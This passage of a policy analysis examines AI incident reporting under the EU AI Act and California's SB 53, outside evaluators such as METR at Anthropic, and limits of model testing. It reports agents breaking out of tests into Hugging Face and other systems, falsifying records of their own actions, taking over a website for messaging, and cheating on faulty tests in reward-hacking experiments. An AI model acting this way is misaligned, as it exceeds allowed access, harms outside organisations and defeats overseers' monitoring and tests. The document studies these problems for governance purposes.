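The statute's wording makes this reading defensible. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, the loss of control didn't count because nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception clause leaves much room for argument. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That sounds like subverting a developer's monitoring, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception.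 But the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, and the state would also have had to find that their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California's legislature wanted timely warning when dangerous capabilities emerge, but the law it passed, SB 53, gave the state no right to a report when hundreds of agents attacked another company. The state learned about the incident from OpenAI's public statement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. With a threshold this high, the state can't easily distinguish a company that has had no reportable incidents from one that hasn't reported them.

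Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener has an interest in defending the bill, since he wrote it and was running for Congress, and he couldn't know how OpenAI would have behaved under it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has called for a stronger SB 53 since the summer.

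### Whether EU duties reach a model that was never released

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to, partly because of how a serious incident is defined. Fischer and Presta say the intrusion arguably falls outside the definition because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding, so it doesn't settle the matter.

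The other disagreement is about whether the duties apply to the model. The lawyer Zhang Ying sets out the case that they don't, in an analysis that appears in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and a "provider" is a company that places a model on the market. On this reading, a company that never places the model on the market never acquires the duties, however dangerous the model is. Article 2(8), as Apollo Research quotes it, supports this reading by excluding from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service.

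Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume the EU AI Act exempts AI they keep in-house. The Commission's guidelines partly support this. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* says a financial firm is covered if its staff use its own model to prepare advice for clients, even if clients never use the model themselves, but a company whose model only helps employees draft internal reports is not.

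OpenAI's research model doesn't fit either example well. No customer depended on it, and OpenAI calls it a prototype, but it affected outsiders such as Hugging Face far more than a tool for drafting reports would. Under the guidelines, the question is what the company uses the model for, and breaking out of a test isn't one of those uses.

Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports that the Commission regards a model's life cycle as starting with its large pre-training run, with the duties applying from then on. The duties would therefore cover the testing of a model that later goes on sale. The case for covering a model that is never sold is weaker, unless a regulator treats the research version and the product as stages of the same model. That is plausible, because developers often build several versions from the same base. One of the research models involved in the break-in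 at OpenAI on 19 July came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI stresses that it was a distinct model with different later training.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Whether an incident is reportable can depend heavily on which models happen to be involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in this incident, was already on sale, so the exclusion for research before release is much harder to apply to it. Had the research model acted alone, as it nearly did, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the intrusion.

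Ending the research exclusion completely would slow down research, including safety research, because developers train many experimental models and would have to meet the full set of duties for each one. But the law could require developers to tell a regulator when an experimental model attacks someone, without imposing the other duties, such as writing a technical file for every model.

### Incidents that nobody formally reported

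Other cases from 2026 suggest that the Hugging Face incident was handled unusually promptly. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent security researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged exploit attempt. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also hadn't filed one for another case, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it to exchange messages.

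Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. Not filing a report would be legal if that reading is right, and the Act's wording doesn't rule it out. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is correct, a report would have contained little of interest. But the AI Office had to learn from outsiders that there was anything to ask about.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar incident soon after. SB 53 covered none of these incidents. As in the Hugging Face intrusion, the models were working on assigned tests when they reached real systems, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's test environment.

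Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a later case in which an Anthropic model that couldn't load a practice copy of a government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department between May and August. None went through. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither case caused the kind of harm that the EU or California definitions describe, although the false tip could easily have hurt somebody.

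The delays had different causes, and a deadline would help with only some of them:

| Incident | Time to notice | Time to tell the victim or public after noticing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | About nine days from the break-in | Same day |
| Anthropic, false police tip | About two months | A week or two |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics portal | Not stated | About a month |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | Not stated | Nearly two months before Google told the public |

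A reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. In the Philadelphia case, nearly all the delay came before discovery, so even a 24-hour limit would have changed little. Better monitoring would have helped more. In the Australian case, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach so it could finish its own investigation, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It has since apologised. A firm deadline and a named official to contact might have prevented this. Google confirmed the Gemini case only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Fischer and Presta.

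### Whether reporting changed anything

After July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it was planning to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly, limited their internet access and set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had followed that rule on 27 June, the test would probably have stopped.

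These changes took OpenAI time and money, and they address the causes of the incident. But they are weak evidence for a legal duty to report, because OpenAI stopped the tests and began tightening its controls on 19 and 20 July, before it had disclosed anything. It had just discovered that its models had broken into another company and that its own systems were no longer secure, and most companies would respond to that without a law requiring it.

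Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July had a clearer effect. When OpenAI's next alert came three days later, nothing linked it to an attack on anyone else. OpenAI's staff then found stolen credentials, asked Hugging Face about them and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Without that exchange, OpenAI might have treated the alert as another internal problem, as it had twice before. Hugging Face, the victim, made the announcement, and neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires developers to notify organisations that their models have attacked.

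The AI Office judged the report it received insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. By late November, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A regulator could use the answers to demand improvements, but so far no company is known to have made a change because the AI Office told it to.

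Publicity has had more visible results. A few days after the researchers revealed the RubyGems case, OpenAI disclosed further incidents and announced a new internal framework for reporting them faster. California's attorney general opened an investigation even though the state had received no report, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. In October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. Hoefer explains that, under these practices, an agent's significant uninstructed actions count as an incident if they compromise the operator's controls, even if nobody outside is affected. The practices also create a way to share near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents. Under these practices, OpenAI would probably have had something to report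 by 5 July.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends making near misses reportable by law, including those in training, testing and internal use. The dates in the Hugging Face case give a rough idea of what this could have achieved. If the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A report on the events of late May would have been due before the intrusion even with a 15-day deadline. But an official would still have had to understand the report, see a danger that OpenAI's own staff had missed with the same facts, and persuade OpenAI to stop its tests. In the July case, a 72-hour deadline would have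 left only three days for this.

A wider duty would also bring in many more reports. In an earlier study, according to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of cases of agents defying their developers' intentions. METR wants companies to log all such cases but investigate only the most serious in depth. That seems sensible, since an office that received every example of a model cheating on a test would struggle to notice the serious ones. GovAI similarly calls for independent investigations only of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Under its proposals, developers would also have to keep the relevant data, plan how to fix what went wrong and show that they had fixed it. Under California's and the EU's present rules, the same failure could happen at a second company that never learned about the first.

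Hoefer points out that the more honest a report is, the more useful it is to someone suing the company. It might say exactly which safeguard failed and which engineer knew. GovAI suggests experimenting with safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. The limits of that protection are difficult to set, because protection generous enough to get OpenAI to describe the decision of 27 June in full might also shield the company from the consequences of that decision.

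## Outside evaluators and regulators: who checks the developer

A developer's account of its own models, including an incident report, is easier to believe if an outsider can check it. Outside evaluators include companies, nonprofits and government institutes. They test models or examine a developer's evidence, but most see only what the developer agrees to show. Regulators can demand information by law but often know less about the technology than evaluators do.

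### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The developer chooses the evaluator, and can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it started looking early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

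A company in a hurry has a reason to choose an undemanding evaluator. The AI Office is therefore working on a system for scoring evaluators, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, evaluators should know the relevant subject and how to test for severe risks, and should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts generally liked the proposal but raised some concerns and suggested clarifying how to score financial independence.

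If the AI Office gave less weight to a clean report from a low-scoring evaluator, developers would gain less by hiring one. But these scores would help less if nearly every qualified firm earned most of its income from the same few developers.

Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, a similar requirement to one that California's legislators removed from SB 53. An auditor usually checks whether a company did what it had committed to do, and may never test the model. The Illinois law's main advantage over voluntary arrangements is that a developer can't opt out of being audited.

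METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, tries to protect its independence by refusing payment. It lives on donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which they measure use), according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

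### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The reports deal partly with automated research, because a company whose models do much of its research might progress faster than anyone could check the results.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

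*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the next report, which came out in August. According to the public version, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

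In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was arguably true, but it did not show how narrow the margin was.

METR published its own assessment of the acceleration on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic could decline their requests, and they neither asked for nor received access to try its unreleased models.

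METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimates of the overall pace varied widely:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
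| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Little would have changed at 1.1 times the earlier pace, but at 2.9 times, Anthropic would now be making nearly three years' worth of its earlier progress every year. METR's judgement therefore depended partly on evidence other than benchmarks, and the public can't see most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

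Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is commercial but also related to safety, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor do it.

The drawback is that readers can't judge the evaluator. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra wants outside scientists to form their own views, and thinks openness makes it much harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. The AI Office could partly solve the problem by requesting the unredacted evidence, which it would have to keep confidential. The public would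 still have to trust the AI Office, but would no longer depend only on an organisation that Anthropic had invited in.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in its amended S-1 filing (November 2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason not to understate a risk to investors.

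### How independent METR is

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

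METR's conclusions are some evidence against the charge of bias. It has said publicly that one Anthropic report didn't support its conclusion, that Anthropic may have missed a crossed threshold in another, and that the published assessment left out most of the best evidence. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write any of this, though friendship could still soften its judgements without anyone noticing.

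Gyges' point about authority is stronger. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR could announce this, and the prospect of embarrassment might deter Anthropic, but METR couldn't make the company delay a model or fix a safeguard.

### The model that Britain did not test

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, the British government's testing institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly (2026) adds in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that similar American organisations did get access.

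Anthropic does not appear to have explained the omission directly. It described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible. Over the summer, the government had temporarily imposed export controls on an earlier Mythos model, so Anthropic had reason to be careful about sharing the new one abroad.

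The explanation was clearer for the next set of models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". That could explain Mythos 5.1 as well, but AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra around the same time. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or American testers had already finished with Astra.

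The break in AISI's access to Anthropic's models was short, because AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But an independent test can be valuable even when the developer has run a similar one. Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's exercises after OpenAI's own test had found no such behaviour. We can't know what those exercises would have revealed about Mythos 5.1.

AISI depends on companies' cooperation. The AI Office can demand access to a model, but it too might have been unable to get access to Mythos 5.1. Most of a developer's duties under the AI Act apply only if it has placed the model on the EU market, and a developer that offers a model only to American organisations has arguably not done so.

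### What the AI Office can do

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a set of powers that increase in severity. The AI Office can:

1. request documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model;
2. evaluate the model itself, if the information is insufficient or the Act's Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, using outside experts if it likes and demanding access to the model and its source code;
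3. require the developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk;
4. require it to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it;
5. seek a fine, which the Commission imposes, of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A developer can also be fined for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model, so fines are not only a last resort.

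A developer that could watch tests by the European Commission's AI Office might learn what to prepare for next time. Draft EU rules would let the Commission make developers switch off logging during its evaluations, according to comments by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. Switching off logging would also make it harder for developers to detect misuse, but only in the Commission's own traffic.

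The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. If a developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. These talks may fix a problem faster than a formal case, and engineers may be more candid. But outsiders can't see what the AI Office asked for or agreed to drop.

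### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggested. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

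The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not ask every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published the required summary of their training data, which should be among the easiest breaches to prove.

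OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after their models got into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In October, Virkkunen said the questions on security included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

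This is an advantage over voluntary disclosure because the company no longer decides when it has said enough. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. But the AI Office has not yet shown publicly that it can use an answer to make a test environment safer, and the dispute about whether the Act covers research before release could obstruct the Office in these two cases.

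Early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that enforcing rules on AI developers may take a while. The European Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms nonetheless took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking detailed questions.

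### Whether the AI Office has enough people

A regulator can request information quickly, but it needs staff who can understand the reply. Christoph says the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and that even fewer outsiders are qualified to evaluate these models. He cites a report in which the group Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

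METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many staff the AI Office needs. Two and a half people spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, or 27.5 person-weeks. At that rate, examining five such questions a year at each of ten developers would take 1,375 person-weeks, or about 30 full-time specialists. That leaves out the staff needed for copyright, incident reports, legal disputes and the hundreds of smaller decisions a regulator has to make. The numbers of questions and developers are invented, but 160 people doesn't look excessive.

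The AI Office's work is also growing. When Christoph wrote in May, the proposed amendments to the AI Act would have made the Office the sole supervisor of products, such as ChatGPT, whose makers also built the underlying model.

Tips from insiders can help a small office decide where to look. An employee may know which test the company skipped, and telling officials could save them weeks of reading. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from downstream developers, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

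### California's penalties and its ability to check

SB 53 gives California much weaker tools. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the statute, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

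| | AI Office | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model itself | Yes, with access to source code | No such power in the statute |
| Taking a model off the market | Yes | No such power in the statute |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The heavier duties in SB 53 apply to developers with revenues above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Suppose a company would lose $20 million by delaying a launch to finish its promised tests, and sees a one in four chance that the state would prove a single violation. The expected penalty is $250,000, far too little to justify the delay. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the same chance of the maximum EU fine would mean an expected fine of €75 million. The company figures and odds are invented, and real penalties may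 be well below the maximum. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and may expose internal documents, which could worry a company more than a $1 million penalty.

The attorney general also has to find out that a violation has happened. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. They conclude that the state still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, California can check a company's documents for consistency but will often struggle to confirm that they describe the model accurately.

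California also has to recruit from a small group of experts. One of the Carnegie report's contributors has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports and risk summaries. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

### Judging a developer by its own standard

Developers in the EU and California write the safety frameworks that officials then use to judge them. Officials can therefore act more easily against a company that violates its framework than against one that follows a weak framework.

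The AI Office has an advantage here, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain. It can argue that a framework falls short of the law, but for that it needs a standard the company didn't write. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, shows one way to develop such a standard. It interprets the Code's rules on who within a company is responsible for risk, using their ordinary meaning, context and purpose as well as practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the main rule into a detailed checklist. An official could use such a checklist to challenge a company that had put nobody in charge of checking its risk management.

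Legal interpretation can settle who should do what, but it can't produce a number for acceptable risk. To judge whether a developer accepts too much risk, the AI Office could compare it with its competitors. The Code requires a "cutting-edge" framework, in the words of artificialintelligenceact.eu, so officials could ask why one company accepts a risk that others guard against. This would expose a company that lagged behind, but it wouldn't help if they all relaxed their standards together. That is a realistic worry, since many of the changes Zhu found in safety frameworks weakened existing commitments.

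A vague framework is even harder to enforce. Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. METR could challenge Anthropic's account of its research speed because Anthropic had mentioned a factor of 2. If the company had written only that the acceleration was not yet dramatic, a calculation of 1.97 would not have contradicted it.

A company that writes a precise framework makes its violations easier to prove, and a penalty for breaking the framework gives it a reason to be vaguer next time. Google DeepMind removed the figure from its threshold for faster research. Whatever its motive, the change makes it harder for an official to show that the company has crossed the threshold. The AI Office could resist such changes by rejecting frameworks with unmeasurable criteria, because the Code requires measurable tiers of risk. California has a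 weaker basis for doing so, because SB 53 doesn't specify how precise a threshold has to be.

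## The argument from breadth of use

A regulator can hold a company only to the tests and limits that somebody thought to write down. Several scholars argue that no such list can be complete for a general-purpose model, however honest the company is and however many experts the regulator employs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether a model's output causes harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting.
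2. Nobody can list in advance all the settings in which people will use a general-purpose model.
3. Documentation and testing therefore have to cover some uses and leave out others.
4. So some serious harms will come from uses that nobody documented or tested.

The first three steps are hard to dispute in general terms. The fourth also assumes that the uses left out can go wrong in ways that don't show up in the uses covered. If good results in hospitals reliably meant good results in law firms, nobody would need to test the model in law firms. Much of the disagreement is about how often results carry over from one use to another.

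Even if the argument is sound, testing can still reduce the risk. But it can't easily show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, because nobody can add up the risks of uses they haven't thought of.

### Three versions of the argument

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) made an early version of this argument in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's draft law sorted AI systems by intended purpose, and ChatGPT didn't have one. If the strict duties began only when somebody used the model for a high-risk purpose, they would come too late to influence its training. But if every such model counted as high-risk because somebody might use it that way, the law could easily over-regulate. The draft also let a developer avoid the strict duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

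Helberger and Diakopoulos considered it "simply impossible to predict" the risks of such widely used models. They proposed a separate category for general-purpose AI and regular monitoring for harm to society, of the kind EU law already required of the largest online platforms. The final AI Act contains something close to both.

In the same month, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) objected in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* to making developers analyse every possible high-risk use, because they thought this was barely feasible. They wanted to move more of the duties to the deployers and users who decide how to use a model.

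Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a stronger claim in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a project deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. To refuse all phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

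A complete list of uses wouldn't solve this problem. Developers know that criminals send phishing emails, but it's often impossible to tell from the text alone whether an email is phishing or marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be placed outside the model, for example in email filters. Their claim is mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents, and they don't regard testing as useless.

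AI agents make the list of uses even harder to write. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats a system as having clear boundaries when a company deploys it and fairly stable risks afterwards. An agent that chooses its own tools and steps may not fit either assumption.

### How many combinations there are

Suppose people in 50 occupations use a model. They fall into 20 user groups (by age and disability, for instance), write in 30 languages and connect the model to 10 sets of tools. That makes 50 × 20 × 30 × 10 = 300,000 combinations. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 tests with no failures to show that a failure rate is probably below 1%. Testing every combination this thoroughly would take 90 million tests.

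A large developer could probably afford to run these tests, but checking the answers would be harder. If a person needed two minutes for each answer, checking them all would take about 1,700 people a full year. Automated graders are much cheaper but make their own mistakes. Even if the model passed every test, its failure rate in each combination could still be nearly 1%, and the developer would have to repeat the tests for the next model. The list of factors is also far too short. Adding one more factor with ten possible values, such as how long the conversation has lasted, would raise the total to 900 million tests.

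Sensible testers don't test every combination, because failures in different combinations often share a cause. If a model confuses milligrams with micrograms in Portuguese, it will probably do so for nurses, pharmacists and parents, so a test with any of them could reveal the problem. The number of tests needed depends on how many factors must coincide to produce a failure.

| What a failure depends on | Combinations to test | Tests, at 300 each |
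|---|---|---|
| One factor, such as the language | 50 | 15,000 |
| Two factors together | 1,500 | 450,000 |
| Three factors together | 30,000 | 9 million |
| All four factors together | 300,000 | 90 million |

The first row needs only 50 combinations because each test covers an occupation, a user group, a language and a set of tools at once. A careful plan can include every pair of values in 1,500 combinations, half a percent of the original total.

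This saving makes it easier to miss failures that depend on three conditions together. A model might give wrong advice only when a benefits adviser asks in Somali about a disabled client, and a plan built around pairs would include that combination only by chance. None of the plans in the table would reliably find a failure that depends on a factor nobody listed.

Testers can also concentrate on the uses where a failure would do the most damage. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this with an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They had 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios, and scored each scenario from 1 (the agent only looks something up) to 5 (it does something irreversible). Their method works in a loop:

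1. Estimate how likely each scenario is to fail, with some randomness so that uncertain scenarios also get a turn.
2. Multiply that estimate by the scenario's damage score.
3. Run the scenario with the highest result.
4. Update the estimates and repeat.

In 50 trials, this adaptive method found 86% of the damage-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found in the same number. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%. Much of the difference came from 24 scenarios that did not fail in any trial. The even spread used a third of its trials on them, compared with 3% for the adaptive method.

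This is a large gain, but about four in ten of the recorded trials failed, so the method had many failures to learn from. If only one trial in 10,000 failed, the first 50 would probably not show where to look, and the method would have to rely on the damage scores. People set those scores in advance, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong score could steer tests away from serious failures. Their rules give the lowest score to a conversation that only provides information, even if the information persuades someone not to see a doctor. They also caution that a scenario with few trials should be considered unexamined rather than safe.

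### How the setting changes the result

The further assumption behind the fourth step is partly empirical, and several recent studies bear on it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small example. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the first attempt lost money. A later version, with improved models and better oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then ran a machine at *The Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Two offices are limited evidence, but someone who had seen only the second trial at Anthropic would have been too optimistic about how the system would perform elsewhere.

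*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers much stronger evidence. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

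When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's submissions. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so a developer that tested only agents working alone would have had almost no warning of the 94% rate.

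Small details also affected how often agents cheated. When one added sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

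Vaid's results also count against the strongest form of the breadth argument, because the models responded very differently to the same setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A developer may therefore be able to train a model to behave well in a setting that leads other models to cheat. The experiments also have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem, and when agents in large networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Now that Vaid has shown the effect, developers can add teams of agents to their tests, which they could have done earlier if someone had thought of it.

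The setting in which a model is used can also make it less harmful than its test results suggest. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. But such experiments put each person into a persuasive conversation from the start. Kalla then worked on a field experiment of what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

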